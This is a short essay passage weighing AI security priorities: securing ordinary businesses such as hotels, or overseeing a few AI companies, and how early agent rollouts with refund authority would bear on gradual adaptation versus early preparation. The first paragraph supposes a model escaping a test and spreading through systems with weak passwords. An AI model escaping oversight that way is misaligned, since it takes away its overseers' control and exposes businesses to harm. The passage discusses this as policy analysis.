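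On this third view, ordinary businesses still matter a little, because a model that gets out of a test can go further if the systems it meets have weak passwords. But the priority would be overseeing a handful of companies, and money spent on securing front desks would do little to prevent the worst outcomes. A supporter of early preparation could reply that the theft of card details from thousands of hotels is worth preventing for its own sake.

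The first large rollouts of agents with real authority will test two of these views. The case for relying on gradual adaptation will be stronger if several chains let agents issue refunds for a few years and lose no more that way than they do to human error and ordinary fraud. An attack that empties the accounts of hundreds of hotels before their insurers have agreed on what to cover would instead strengthen the case for preparing early. Neither result would change the mind of someone whose main worry is what AI companies do with unreleased models.
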